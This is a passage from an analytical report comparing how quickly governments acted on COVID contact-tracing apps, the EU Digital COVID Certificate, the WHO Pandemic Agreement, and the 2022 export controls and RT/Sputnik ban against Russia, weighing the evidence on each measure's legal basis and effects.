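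Apple and Google continued to influence the NHS app after its design was chosen. They later blocked an update that would have used people's logs of the venues they had visited, and they had to approve which anonymous data the app sent to health officials. British ministers therefore could not decide alone what the app did, although they could order, pay for and advertise it.

The defence of Apple and Google is that somebody had to stop governments from building large records of who met whom, and the companies did so. The Ada Lovelace Institute found misuse of centralised systems, but no case in which anyone had misused data from an app on the Apple–Google system. This is decent evidence that the design protected people, but the objection is about who had the authority to choose. Two companies that can refuse a government's request may do so for bad reasons as well as good ones, and voters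 cannot remove them.

### The legal basis and the Singapore police

Eight countries illustrate two ways of giving digital tracing a legal basis. Australia, France, Italy and Switzerland followed a data-protection model. They wrote special rules that limited what an app could collect, and they kept its use voluntary. Ghana, Israel, South Africa and South Korea followed an emergency-response model, in which the government used crisis powers to collect location data from phone networks without users' consent. The United States passed no federal law specifically about digital tracing.

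The emergency-response model was quick because it didn't require an app or voluntary participation. On 23 March 2020, Ghana's president ordered phone companies to hand over data. South Africa authorised a central tracing database in April. In September it added a voluntary app on the Apple–Google system but kept its power to demand data from phone companies.

Legal safeguards did not necessarily take long. France issued the decree for StopCovid four days before the launch, and Australia turned a draft into a statute in ten days. Italy issued its decree on 30 April, about six weeks before its app. Switzerland may be an exception, since it began a pilot on 25 May but launched nationally only on 25 June, six days after the date of the law authorising the app. In most of these countries, software seems to have caused more delay than legislation.

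Governments often used emergency powers with little oversight, as the Israeli court cases showed. The data-protection model gave health officials less information, and constant talk of privacy may have made people suspicious of the apps. But an app with strong privacy protection could still attract many users. Ireland's app, which used the Apple–Google system, had 1.3 million downloads in eight days in a country of about five million people. India's Aarogya Setu app gained 100 million users in 41 days, partly because the government made it compulsory for employees. The government softened this rule to "best effort" on 17 May after a court challenge.

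Older laws can affect how a new database is used, as they did in Singapore. The country's Criminal Procedure Code already allowed the police to obtain data for investigations, and this power extended to data from its contact-tracing app, TraceTogether. In January 2021 a minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said that the police had used the app's data in a murder case. The government then amended its COVID-19 law to restrict police use of the data to investigations of serious offences.

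Strict privacy law does not always stop police from using contact-tracing data. Germany has some of the most comprehensive data-protection rules in the world, yet its police used data from Luca, an app for checking in at restaurants and events, in a murder investigation. A design that never creates a central record probably protects users better than the law does, because it leaves police with much less data to request.

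### Whether the apps prevented infections

The best evidence that an app can work comes from England and Wales. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) studied the NHS app from its launch to the end of December 2020. About 6 percent of the people the app notified later reported a positive test, similar to the 6.9 percent among close contacts whom human tracers reached around that time. The app also found just over four contacts for each consenting patient, compared with 1.8 for human tracers.

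The researchers estimated the number of infections averted in two ways. The first was a model based on the number of notifications, the share of notified people who were infected, and how well people kept to quarantine, which gave 284,000 cases averted (plausible range 108,000 to 450,000). The second compared local areas with more and fewer app users and gave 594,000 (95 percent confidence interval 317,000 to 914,000). About 1.9 million cases occurred in the period.

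App users tended to live in richer and more rural places, which could have had fewer infections anyway. The researchers therefore compared only neighbouring areas with similar case numbers before the launch. But the app was not assigned to areas at random, so other differences between them may have inflated the second estimate. The first estimate may be too low, because it leaves out people who kept their distance simply because the app was running. Wymant and colleagues think the truth probably lies between the two.

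An update to the app on 29 October 2020 provided a partial test. It lowered the threshold for a warning, and notifications per patient rose by a factor of 2.9. The estimated effect rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. The model would have produced such a rise anyway, because its estimate depends on the number of notifications. The comparison of areas also showed a larger effect after the update, which is stronger evidence, although a national lockdown and a new variant arrived in the same months.

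Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, extended the model to the app's whole first year. For each day they multiplied five quantities:

cases averted = N × p × f × r × C

N is the number of notifications, and p is the share of notified people who were infected. The term f is the fraction of the infectious period between when the person was notified and when they learned of the infection in some other way. The term r is the reduction in risky contacts during that time, and C is the number of infections that would otherwise have followed.

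The app averted an estimated 1 million cases in total, ranging from 450,000 to 1.4 million depending on the assumptions. Those cases would have led to about 44,000 hospital cases and 9,600 deaths. The app sent about 7 million notifications over the year, or roughly seven for every case averted.

Phones reported notifications directly, and throughout the year, notified users' odds of testing positive were at least 2.4 times those of other users. How users changed their behaviour after a notification is much less certain. Kendall and colleagues assumed that a notification cut risky contacts by 60 percent before the Delta variant spread in May 2021 and by 40 percent afterwards. Earlier British surveys had found that anywhere from 11 percent to more than 80 percent of people in quarantine followed the rules.

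The result also depends heavily on C. If about 6 percent of notified people were infected throughout the year, as in the first months, the app warned some 420,000 infected people. Averting a million cases would then mean preventing more than two cases for each infected person warned, which is possible only if many infections would have led to long chains of further infections. The model also assumes that the government would have imposed the same restrictions without the app, but more infections might have brought an earlier lockdown.

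Some of the researchers had supported the app's development or worked for the health agency responsible for it. But the teams published their assumptions and ranges, and the comparison of areas does not depend on the model. The app very probably prevented hundreds of thousands of infections, and a million is a reasonable central estimate.

Evidence from other countries is thinner. *The role of digital tools and emerging devices in COVID-19 contact tracing*, a 2024 systematic review, covers 37 studies, of which 24 were modelling studies. It reports that digital tracing cut infections and deaths by over 60 percent, but figures like this are best read as estimates of what apps could do under favourable conditions. The Ada Lovelace Institute also found that governments rarely decided in advance how they would judge success, which made later evaluation difficult.

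Norway's first app worked technically, but that was not enough to keep it running. Using data from 12.5 percent of the country's adults, Elmokashfi, Sundnes and colleagues (2021), in *Nationwide rollout reveals efficacy of epidemic control through digital contact tracing*, measured its technical tracing efficacy at 80 percent. They estimated that at least 11 percent of the close contacts it discovered could not have been identified by human tracers. But the app stored location data centrally, and Norway's data-protection authority acted against it in June 2020 and banned its data processing in July. The authority doubted that the intrusion was worthwhile when the country had so few infections.

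### Fast launches and useful systems

Among five prominent apps, an early launch did not go with good results.

| App | Launch | Days after China's alert | Where matching took place | What is known of its results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceTogether | 20 March | 80 | health ministry, after a positive test | found no contacts in one small hospital trial |
| COVIDSafe | 26 April | 117 | government server | few contacts that human tracers had missed |
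| StopCovid | 2 June | 154 | government server | 14 warnings in three weeks |
| Corona-Warn-App | 16 June | 168 | phones | 24 million downloads by December 2020 |
| NHS COVID-19 | 24 September | 268 | phones | about 1 million cases averted in a year |

Delay itself did not improve the apps. Governments that launched early did so before Apple and Google had released their tool, and then had to decide whether to rebuild their apps with it. Australia decided not to, and a deputy chief medical officer said in 2020 that there was "no way" the country would move to the companies' system.

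COVIDSafe had 7.9 million registrations, about 30 percent of Australia's population. The NHS app had active users equal to 23 percent of the population in December 2020. Registrations overstate use, but a lack of initial interest cannot explain the difference in results. Only 792 infected people uploaded data from COVIDSafe, and those uploads identified 2,829 potential close contacts, according to the Department of Health and Aged Care's *Fourth and final report on the operation and effectiveness of COVIDSafe* (2023).

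The most detailed evaluation covered New South Wales from May to November 2020. COVIDSafe detected 15 percent of the close contacts it should have, and only 39 percent of the people it flagged were close contacts by the tracers' definition. It found 17 contacts whom the tracers had missed, or 0.07 percent of all close contacts in the state. Checking its results took the tracers extra time.

Mark Butler, health minister in the government that shut the app down, gave the same number of contacts, 17, as the national total in *Failed COVIDSafe app deleted*. He put the cost at more than A$21 million and said the app had found only two infected people whom tracers had not. But New South Wales produced only 125 of the 792 uploads, while Victoria produced 661. The national total may repeat the New South Wales result. If so, the true number is probably somewhat higher. Even several times as many contacts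 would be a poor return on A$21 million.

The gap between Australia and Britain partly reflects differences in their epidemics. New South Wales had 619 cases in the six months of the evaluation, and its tracers identified about 41 close contacts per case, so even a good app would have had few left to find. In England and Wales, human tracers were dealing with hundreds of thousands of cases a month by the end of 2020 and reached fewer than two contacts per case. But low case numbers do not explain why COVIDSafe missed so many contacts among its own users.

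No infected user uploaded data after May 2021, but the app stayed in operation for another 15 months. Its statute had no fixed expiry date, and the scheme was to end when a minister decided the app was no longer needed. That decision took effect on 16 August 2022. The Department of Health and Aged Care deleted the data within seven weeks, and the statute was automatically repealed in November.

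## The EU Digital COVID Certificate of 2021

In 2021 the European Union created a single digital certificate system that every member state had to accept by law, which it had not done for contact-tracing apps. The EU Digital COVID Certificate was a QR code, on a phone or on paper, that recorded a COVID-19 vaccination, a negative test or a past infection. Apple and Google had largely set the standard for the apps, but governments negotiated the certificate themselves and agreed to be bound by it. It is the clearest case from the pandemic of governments agreeing to coordinate a digital measure across borders.

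### From proposal to use in 106 days

By early 2021 many member states had launched their own vaccination certificates or planned to. Airlines and border officials faced a mass of incompatible documents, and the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/953* (2021) gives this as a reason for a common format. The format had to be ready by the summer holidays.

| Date in 2021 | Step | Days from the proposal |
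|---|---|---|
| 12 March | National experts outline a system for trusting one another's certificates | 5 days before |
| 17 March | The European Commission proposes the regulation | 0 |
| 21 April | National experts agree the technical specification | 35 |
| 10 May | Countries start testing the gateway, an EU server that links their certificate systems | 54 |
| 20 May | Parliament and Council reach a provisional agreement | 64 |
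| 1 June | The gateway opens and seven countries start issuing certificates | 76 |
| 14 June | Parliament and Council sign the regulation | 89 |
| 1 July | The regulation applies in all member states | 106 |

The law creating the EU Digital COVID Certificate went through the EU's ordinary legislative procedure in 89 days. That procedure typically takes about a year and a half, and can take much longer if a law is contested. In its press release of 20 May, *EU Digital COVID Certificate* (2021), the Commission called the two months to a provisional agreement "record time".

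The system was ready so soon after the law mainly because the technical work went ahead before the law was passed. The national experts belonged to the eHealth Network, a voluntary body of digital-health authorities set up under a 2011 directive. The eHealth Network (2021) dates its specification to 21 April, while Agence Europe's *Agreement by Member States on technical specifications of future digital green certificate* (2021) gives 22 April. Engineers therefore had an agreed format about a month before politicians agreed on the law's text. By 1 June, 22 countries had tested the gateway successfully, according to Europe Direct, the EU's information service. The Commission also published free software for issuing and checking certificates, which 12 member states used, according to a news article from 1 June, *EU Digital COVID Certificate* (2021).

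The EU looks quick at 106 days partly because the count starts from its own proposal. A fairer trigger is 21 December 2020, when the EU authorised its first COVID-19 vaccine and the need for vaccination certificates became foreseeable. From that date, the time to order was 175 days and the time to coordination was 192 days. From China's alert to the WHO, the starting point used for the tracing apps, the time to coordination was 548 days.

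The system was working almost as soon as the law applied. All 30 EU and European Economic Area countries had connected to the gateway in time for 1 July, according to *EU Digital COVID Certificate enters into application in the EU* (2021), a statement from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Twenty-one member states had begun issuing certificates early, and the total issued already exceeded 200 million. States that needed longer had until 12 August.

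### How a signed QR code works

The certificate relied on digital signatures, which use a pair of linked keys. The issuer signs with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone may hold the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. Georgoulias, Pedersen and colleagues (2021), in *COVID-19 vaccination certificates in the Darkweb*, describe the process for a vaccination:

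1. The vaccination centre enters the person's name and date of birth, the vaccine, the dose and the date. The record also receives a unique identifier.
2. Software reduces this record to a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. A national server signs the hash with the issuer's private key.
3. The software compresses the record and the signature together into a QR code, which the holder keeps on a phone or prints.
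4. Each country sends its issuers' public keys to the EU gateway. The other countries collect them, and their checking apps refresh the list every 24 hours.
5. A checker scans the code. The app recalculates the hash from the record and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches.

In symbols, if m is the record and H the hash function, the issuer computes

s = Sign(private key, H(m))

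and puts m and s in the QR code. The app accepts the certificate only if Verify(public key, H(m), s) gives "true". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1073* (2021) set the algorithms and the format. It also let countries reuse the key infrastructure that already secured their electronic passports.

This design removed the need for a central database of health records. The code carried the medical facts and the app already held the key needed to verify them, so checks could take place offline, and the issuer did not learn where or when anyone used a certificate. The gateway stored only health authorities' public keys, which reveal nothing about patients. The regulation also barred checkers from keeping the data they saw. Countries still had national vaccination records, but none had to give another country access to them. Europe's governments had spent much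 of 2020 arguing over whether tracing apps should store data centrally, and the certificate largely avoided that argument.

A certificate's signature identifies its issuer but can't prove that the vaccination took place. Georgoulias and colleagues examined 17 dark-web marketplaces and 10 vendor shops that offered certificates, at prices from $39 to almost $2,800. Some sellers displayed samples, which the official French and Danish apps accepted when the researchers scanned them. The forgers probably had access to an issuing system or a signing key. The study does not show how common such forgeries were, and many of the other offers may have been scams.

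Countries could revoke a fraudulent certificate by adding its identifier to a list, but they could not exchange these lists automatically through the gateway until about March 2022, when travel requirements were already disappearing.

### Spread and expiry

Member states had issued more than 2.2 billion certificates by 31 October 2022, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)753* (2022). About 1.4 billion recorded vaccinations, 661 million tests and 96 million recoveries. The number of people holding certificates was much smaller, since each dose and each test produced a separate one.

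The system also spread well beyond Europe, and by late 2022, 49 non-EU countries and territories had connected to it, for a total of 76. Once a government showed that its certificates met the technical and security requirements, the Commission issued a decision recognising them as equivalent, with no need for a treaty. The Commission asked all of these countries to accept EU certificates in return, though the regulation did not require it. The United States, by contrast, had no common system even at home. President Biden left the matter to the states, and Georgoulias and colleagues counted seven of the 50 with a mobile app in October 2021.

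EU governments soon used the certificate for much more than travel. EU law neither required nor prohibited this. In a November 2022 survey, all 25 member states that replied said they had used it domestically, most often for events, cultural activities and restaurants. Fewer had required it at workplaces, in schools or on public transport. The regulation did encourage states that ran their own domestic passes to accept the EU certificate too, so that visitors would not need a second document.

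The regulation had a sunset clause of 30 June 2022. On 29 June, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/1034* (2022) extended it for a year. By then the extension was a precaution. The number of member states requiring the certificate from travellers had fallen from 17 in March to seven in May, and it reached zero in August. Five states still used the certificate domestically that month, for access to places such as hospitals and nursing homes. The EU did not renew the regulation again, and it lapsed on 30 June 2023, after two years in application.

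The technology remained in use after the law expired. In June 2023 the WHO adopted the EU system as the basis for a global network for digital health certificates, and its specification for that network, SMART Trust, uses the same signed format. However, the European Court of Auditors' *Tools facilitating travel within the EU during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2023) criticises the EU's lack of a procedure for reactivating the system quickly in another emergency.

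### Effects on vaccination and travel

The best evidence on vaccination concerns the domestic passes. France announced on 12 July 2021 that people would need a certificate for many public places, Italy followed on 22 July and Germany on 10 August. Oliu-Barton, Pradelski and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of COVID certificates on vaccine uptake*, estimated how many people would have had a first dose by the end of the year without these announcements. They used a model of how innovations spread, which in its standard form is

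dV/dt = (p + qV) × (M − V)

V is the share of the population already vaccinated, and M is the ceiling on that share. The term p is the rate at which people decide on their own to get vaccinated, and q measures how strongly they follow others. The difference between actual vaccinations and the model's curve is the estimated effect of the certificates.

The approach assumes that nothing else disturbed the trend, a strong assumption for the summer in which the Delta variant spread. The researchers therefore also compared each country with a weighted mix of countries that had no such pass, a method called synthetic control. The results agreed until the end of September, after which too few countries without passes remained for comparison. The researchers also cite Mills and Rüttenauer, who used synthetic control, and Karaivanov and colleagues, who used time series.

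| Extra first doses, in percentage points of the population | France | Germany | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliu-Barton and colleagues, to the end of 2021 | 13.0 (9.7 to 14.9) | 6.2 (2.6 to 6.9) | 9.7 (5.4 to 12.3) |
| Mills and Rüttenauer, to 40 days after the start | 12.8 (8.8 to 18.8) | 2.5 (−4.3 to 6.7) | 6.6 (2.6 to 12.7) |
| Karaivanov and colleagues, to 31 October 2021 | 8 | 4.7 | 12.1 |

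The effect in France looks real and large, since even the lowest estimate is equivalent to more than five million people. The effect in Germany is doubtful because rules differed between regions and depended on local infection rates. A 2023 scoping review, *The barriers, facilitators and association of vaccine certificates on COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, also reports an analysis that found no significant change in Germany or Denmark. In a small French survey covered by the review, 72 of 199 respondents named the certificate as a reason for getting vaccinated, and 45 said it had no influence.

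Oliu-Barton and colleagues also estimated that the extra vaccinations prevented about 4,000 deaths in France and 1,300 in Italy by the end of 2021. Their estimate for Germany was 1,100, but the range included zero. These figures leave out any reduction in transmission, so they may be too low.

The EU regulation accounts for at most part of this. France could have built a national pass without it, and the studies measure the effects of restricting access to cafés and trains, not of agreeing on a QR code. Still, the French announcement came 11 days after the regulation began to apply, and a working certificate must have made such a policy easier to introduce.

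The evidence on travel comes from weaker study designs. The European Court of Auditors found that member states had harmonised their travel rules considerably within a month of the regulation's entry into force, and concluded that the certificate was effective in facilitating travel. The Commission also cites the recovery in flights, which by October 2022 were 15 percent below their 2019 level. But vaccination and milder variants would have revived air travel anyway. The change in travel rules is better evidence of the certificate's effect because the regulation was meant to harmonise them directly.

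### Fairness and compulsion

When the Commission made its proposal, many younger people could not yet get a vaccine. A certificate that exempted vaccinated people from quarantine would therefore give them a privilege that others could not get. The EU responded by including tests and recoveries, making certificates free, and stating that nobody needed one to exercise the right to free movement. The Commission also committed €100 million to make tests affordable. These measures only partly solved the problem, because an unvaccinated traveller might still need a new test for every trip.

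People vaccinated outside the EU had a separate complaint, because a state that waived restrictions for vaccinated travellers only had to recognise vaccines that the EU had authorised. It could choose whether to recognise others, including those on the WHO's emergency list.

Opponents also argued that the certificate amounted to compulsory medical treatment. In *Abenante and Others v Parliament and Council*, the applicants asked the EU's General Court to annul the regulation, arguing that it tied free movement to vaccination or testing and discriminated against the unvaccinated. The court dismissed the case as inadmissible in April 2022. It reasoned that any obligation to show a certificate came from national law, and that annulment would leave travellers worse off, since states could still demand proof but would no longer have to accept one another's certificates. In October it dismissed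 two challenges to a rule that made certificates for a first course of vaccination invalid for travel after 270 days. The European Commission reports that the court again found no obligation, even an indirect one, to have a booster.

The court's reasoning is sound about who was legally responsible, but it does not settle the complaint. The EU built the tool that made national restrictions easy to enforce, and every government that answered the survey used it that way. It is also hard to maintain that nobody came under pressure, because that pressure produced the extra vaccinations found in the vaccination studies. Oliu-Barton and colleagues defend certificates as a more inclusive alternative to a vaccine mandate. That defence is reasonable where a negative test gives the same access, but much less so where only vaccination counts.

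### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

The WHO's member states decided in December 2021 to negotiate a global agreement on pandemics. According to the WHO, they adopted it on 20 May 2025, almost three and a half years later. The Pandemic Agreement is legally binding in form, but it is still not in force. Countries cannot sign it until they have agreed on an annex on access to pathogens and benefit sharing, and 60 of them must then ratify it.

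The annex would have countries quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences in exchange for fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Governments had hoped to finish it for the World Health Assembly of May 2026, but in July the WHO (2026) reported that they needed more time. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) lists matters still open in September, including the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential, the role of sequence databases and the duties of a country that detects a new pathogen. Some delegations saw "no reason for Parties to rush". *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (Health Policy Watch, 2026) reports that one of the agreement's architects disagreed and warned about the effects of delay.

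Brazil's ambassador said two weeks of talks in November brought considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). The new target is May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). If governments meet it, the text will have taken about five and a half years, not counting ratification.

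Institutions explain some of the difference. The EU already had a parliament, a civil service and a court before the crisis. Its governments could pass the regulation by qualified majority, so no single government could veto it, and it bound every member state without ratification. The WHO has no comparable power to legislate for its members.

But EU institutions did not guarantee success. In the same period the Commission built a digital passenger locator form, which recorded travellers' contact details, and a platform for exchanging the forms. The European Court of Auditors found that member states made little use of either because both arrived after some countries had built their own and governments had legal doubts about them. Fast coordination also did not require EU membership, since 49 outside countries and territories joined the certificate system.

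The content of the two agreements probably matters more. For the certificate, governments had to agree to recognise one another's paperwork. They kept the right to decide whether to restrict travel, and nearly all of them wanted tourists back by July. For the pandemic annex, governments have to agree on who will receive scarce vaccines in a future emergency and what drug companies must give up. Some countries stand to lose from almost any answer, and since the acute phase of COVID-19 passed, governments have faced no deadline like the summer of 2021 that would force them to choose.

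## Export controls and broadcasting bans after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The same day, the United States restricted exports of chips, computers and telecoms equipment to Russia, and the EU adopted similar controls a day later. On 1 March the EU banned RT and Sputnik, two Russian state-controlled media outlets. European governments took no joint action this quickly during the pandemic. But they had spent months preparing the export controls, and Russia had strong reasons to evade both measures.

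The table counts days from the invasion.

| Measure | Adopted | In force | Early or later evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export rule | 24 February (day 0) | 24 February (day 0) | direct US exports of newly restricted goods down 99 percent by value in about five weeks |
| EU export regulation | 25 February (day 1) | 26 February (day 2) | unclear |
| EU ban on RT and Sputnik | 1 March (day 5) | 2 March (day 6) | in 2025, internet providers blocked under a quarter of attempts to reach banned sites |

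### How US law reached goods made abroad

The United States amended existing export law, which it would also apply to AI models in June 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control agency in the US Department of Commerce, issued the amendment directly as a final rule. *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022) took effect on 24 February, although the official gazette did not print it until 3 March. Exporters needed a licence to send Russia anything in seven categories of the US control list, which run from electronics and computers to ships and aircraft. The agency would refuse almost all applications, but would review those for a few purposes, such as flight safety and humanitarian aid, case by case.

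A ban on shipments from the United States alone would have left Russia free to buy from factories elsewhere. The agency therefore used a foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to goods made abroad with US technology. The version for Russia had two tests:

1. The item is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or it comes from a plant whose equipment is itself a direct product of such technology.
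2. The exporter knows that the item is going to Russia, or that somebody will use it to make parts or equipment in Russia or for Russia.

An item that meets both tests needs a US licence, wherever it is made. For example, a company that makes a controlled chip in Malaysia, on a machine built with US technology, must apply for a licence if it knows the chip is for a Russian customer, and the US government will normally refuse. The rule also covers a company that sends a half-finished chip to a second country knowing that the final product is for Russia.

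A stricter version applied to 49 Russian organisations with military links. It covered even ordinary goods not on the control list, except food, medicine and a few other items, and the agency would refuse every application.

Chipmakers in many countries depended on American software and machines, which made US technology a chokepoint. The US rule also gave other governments a reason to join, because it exempted countries that had committed to "substantially similar" controls, so that companies there would answer to their own government instead of to Washington. The first 32 exempt countries were the 27 EU members, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

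Some of these 32 governments had promised controls but not yet introduced them, so the list overstates how many had acted on the first day. The US Department of Commerce says the number of partners later rose to 37, and describes the pace and depth of the alignment as unprecedented in export control. On 2 March the United States extended its controls to Belarus, Russia's ally.

The EU's regulation banned exports to Russia of oil-refining technology, aviation technology and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). Global Trade Alert's *EU* (2022) dates the regulation's implementation to 26 February, a Saturday. Ireland's customs service notified exporters the same day (Revenue's *eCustoms Helpdesk Notification* (2022)).

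Each government acted under its own law, but the measures were coordinated, since the partners had agreed on the content beforehand and the United States formally recognised the others' controls. Time to coordination, measured from the invasion, was about two days for the United States and the EU and longer for the whole group.

### The months before the invasion

The work took longer than two days. Russia began massing troops near Ukraine in spring 2021, and EU leaders first asked for options for further sanctions in June of that year, according to the General Court of the European Union's *RT France v Council of the European Union* (2022). On 16 December, the leaders warned that an attack would have "massive consequences", including sanctions coordinated with partners. The EU's time to order was 245 days from the June request and 71 days from the December warning.

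The hardest bargaining took place in February, when American negotiators met their counterparts in Brussels, Paris, London and Berlin, often for six hours at a time, according to US officials interviewed by Fortune (2022). European governments were reluctant to ban some exports because their companies would lose several billion dollars a year in sales. When talks stalled, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo telephoned her counterparts and, by her account, told them that they would not want to be holding out once "the body bags are coming out of Ukraine". All of them agreed before the invasion.

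The legal text also seems to have been well advanced. Three weeks before the invasion, the Bureau of Industry and Security had published a reorganised version of its foreign direct product rules, and the Russia rule corrected a drafting error in it. The reorganisation may have had nothing to do with Russia. The Russia rule's docket number is better evidence. It begins with 220215, which appears to be a date. If it is, the agency had a text on file by 15 February, nine days before the invasion.

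The account of the negotiations comes mostly from American officials, who may exaggerate their own part in them. But the preparation itself is not in doubt. The EU's own conclusions document it, and the US Department of Commerce says the allies "worked together for months to release regulations essentially in lockstep".

Preparation explains nearly all of the apparent speed of the export controls. Dozens of governments could not have drafted matching lists of banned goods, and settled who would bear the cost, in a day. Existing law also helped, because the EU only had to amend a sanctions regulation it had passed in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. The COVID certificate took 89 days to become law even though, unlike EU sanctions, it did not need the consent of every member state.

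But governments need a reason to prepare. According to KSL's *'Do the right thing'*, Raimondo thought the threat of an imminent attack had driven both the agreement and its timetable. The allies could see the crisis coming, the troops on the border gave them a deadline, and they knew who the target would be. A pandemic or a sudden software failure offers much less of this.

The EU adopted a binding ban on RT and Sputnik five days after the invasion, almost as quickly as the export controls. In May 2021 its governments had called in general terms for further strengthening the EU's defences against disinformation, but there is no sign that they spent months negotiating over these two outlets. The ban could pass without long preparation because it was a simple measure, a sanctions regulation was already in place, and every government was alarmed. It listed six names and cost European industry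 very little. The export controls needed the earlier talks because they required companies to give up billions.

### Whether the export controls held

American exporters appear to have complied almost at once. Thea Kendler, the US official in charge of export administration, said in a speech on 30 March 2022 that the value of US exports of the newly restricted items to Russia was 99 percent lower than in the same period a year earlier. Air Freight News' *Tech sanctions have hit Russia harder than expected, Biden official says* (2022) presents this as a sign that the sanctions were working better than planned.

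The 99 percent figure is less impressive than it looks, because legal exports should collapse when a government refuses nearly all licences. It also covers only goods shipped directly from the United States. Whether Russia ran short of chips depended on what it could still get elsewhere, including American chips resold by traders in third countries. Kendler herself said officials had "never expected" export controls to have immediate effects.

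Resale through third countries is the obvious weakness of a rule that depends on what the exporter knows. A chipmaker that sells to a distributor in good faith has done nothing wrong if the distributor's customer then ships the chips to Russia. The customer has broken US law, but it may be a small foreign trading company that US courts cannot easily reach. The US government's main recourse is to put the company on the Entity List, which cuts it off from US goods, but its owners can then set up another company.

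US officials acted against companies outside Russia within two weeks of the invasion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Further Imposition of Sanctions Against Russia With the Addition of Certain Entities* (2022), published on 9 March, added 91 organisations in ten countries to the Entity List, including Kazakhstan, Singapore and Belize. Six of the ten countries, including Spain and the United Kingdom, belonged to the coalition, so companies could be listed even if their own government had joined.

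Six months after the invasion, Alan Estevez, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, predicted that the controls would "only continue to bite harder" as the war went on (*Six Months into Russian Invasion, Commerce Actions Making a Difference*). His prediction is weak evidence that the controls work, because he was responsible for them. It is plausible for machines that need spare parts and software updates, but less so for small, cheap chips, because smugglers get better with practice.

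The time to effect therefore depends on which effect is measured. Legal trade from the United States to Russia almost stopped within weeks. Depriving Russia's arms industry of foreign chips was bound to take longer, and the early export figures cannot show that it happened.

Global Trade Alert's database lists no revocation date for the EU's export ban. The export ban is part of the same 2014 regulation as the ban on RT, which European courts were still applying in July 2026.

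### The ban on RT and Sputnik

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced the ban on RT and Sputnik on Sunday 27 February, in the same statement as the closure of EU airspace to Russian aircraft (European Commission (2022)). The Council, which represents the member governments, adopted the ban on Tuesday, and it took effect on Wednesday 2 March. Reuters called it unprecedented (Foo (2022), *EU bans RT, Sputnik over Ukraine disinformation*).

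The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/350* (2022) suspended the broadcasting licences of Sputnik and five RT channels (English, British, German, French and Spanish). It forbade "operators" to broadcast the channels' content or help anyone else do so, whether by cable, satellite, internet providers, video-sharing platforms or apps. It also forbade anyone from knowingly helping to get round the ban. Because it was a regulation, it bound companies in all 27 EU countries without any national law.

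The ban seems to have affected television quickly. RT France complained to the EU's General Court that its suppliers were refusing to work with it and that the ban amounted to stopping its whole business. It had an interest in stressing the damage, but a channel without a licence or a distributor clearly has few ways left to broadcast.

In June 2022 the Council named further outlets to be banned, but this time the ban would take effect only on 25 June, and only if the Council confirmed it after examining each case, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. By June 2023 the EU had banned eleven more Russian media organisations (IIEA's *Censorship and Foreign Propaganda in the EU*).

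### RT France's challenge and the court's answer

RT France sued on 8 March, a week after the Council's decision. It pointed out that nobody had heard its side before the ban and that the French broadcasting regulator had never penalised it. It argued that a total ban on a news service was censorship whatever the service's editorial line, and that reporting Russia's view could be wrong only if broadcasters were limited to majority opinion. It also doubted that the ban was temporary, since the Council could renew it at will.

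On 30 March 2022, the General Court refused to suspend the ban, and on 27 July it rejected RT France's whole case. The proceedings took four months and 19 days, and the ruling was its Grand Chamber's first under the expedited procedure, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Grand Chamber of the General Court dismisses RT France’s application* (2022).

The judges held that the EU could ban RT France without hearing it first, because the EU had to act in the first days of the war, when people expected the fighting to be short. In their view, waiting for RT France's comments would have made the ban pointless. They added that a hearing could not have changed the result, because the programmes in question had already been broadcast.

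On free expression they applied the four conditions that EU law sets for any restriction:

- It must have a basis in law. The EU treaties' provisions on sanctions supplied one.
- It must leave the essence of the right intact. The judges thought it did, because the ban was temporary and RT France could still do research and interviews in the EU and broadcast outside it.
- It must serve a recognised public interest. The Council named two, protecting public order in the EU and putting pressure on Russia to end the war.
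- It must be proportionate. The judges reviewed RT France's output, above all its programmes from 24 to 27 February, in which guest after guest called the invasion defensive and presenters seldom objected. They also considered milder measures. They thought that banning particular items was unworkable on a rolling news channel and that a warning banner would achieve little.

In *RT France v. Council*, the legal scholars Ó Fathaigh and Voorhoof (2022) saw "serious questions" about the court's reasoning and described the judgment as arguably a deeply problematic application of European and international law.

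The judges had good evidence of what RT France broadcast, but much less about whether banning it would protect anyone. They accepted that the ban was suited to its aims largely because the Council has broad discretion in foreign policy, and did not ask how many people watched the channel or whether it changed their minds. A court may not be able to reasonably demand more for a decision taken in the first week of a war.

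The General Court's reasoning for upholding the ban is harder to defend years later. The urgency argument depended on a war that was expected to be brief, and the proportionality argument depended partly on the ban being temporary. The ban was due to expire on 31 July 2022, but on 26 July, the day before the judgment, the Council extended it to 31 January 2023 (Kukava (2022), in *Temporary Prohibition of Broadcasting of RT France in the EU*). It still applied four years later. On the court's reading, the ban loses its justification once either the war or the propaganda campaign stops, and RT France could not bring about either by changing its own programmes. Israel's Supreme Court had become more demanding with each month that phone tracking continued. The General Court ruled too early to apply such a test, and it left the renewals to the Council.

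### Access to the banned sites

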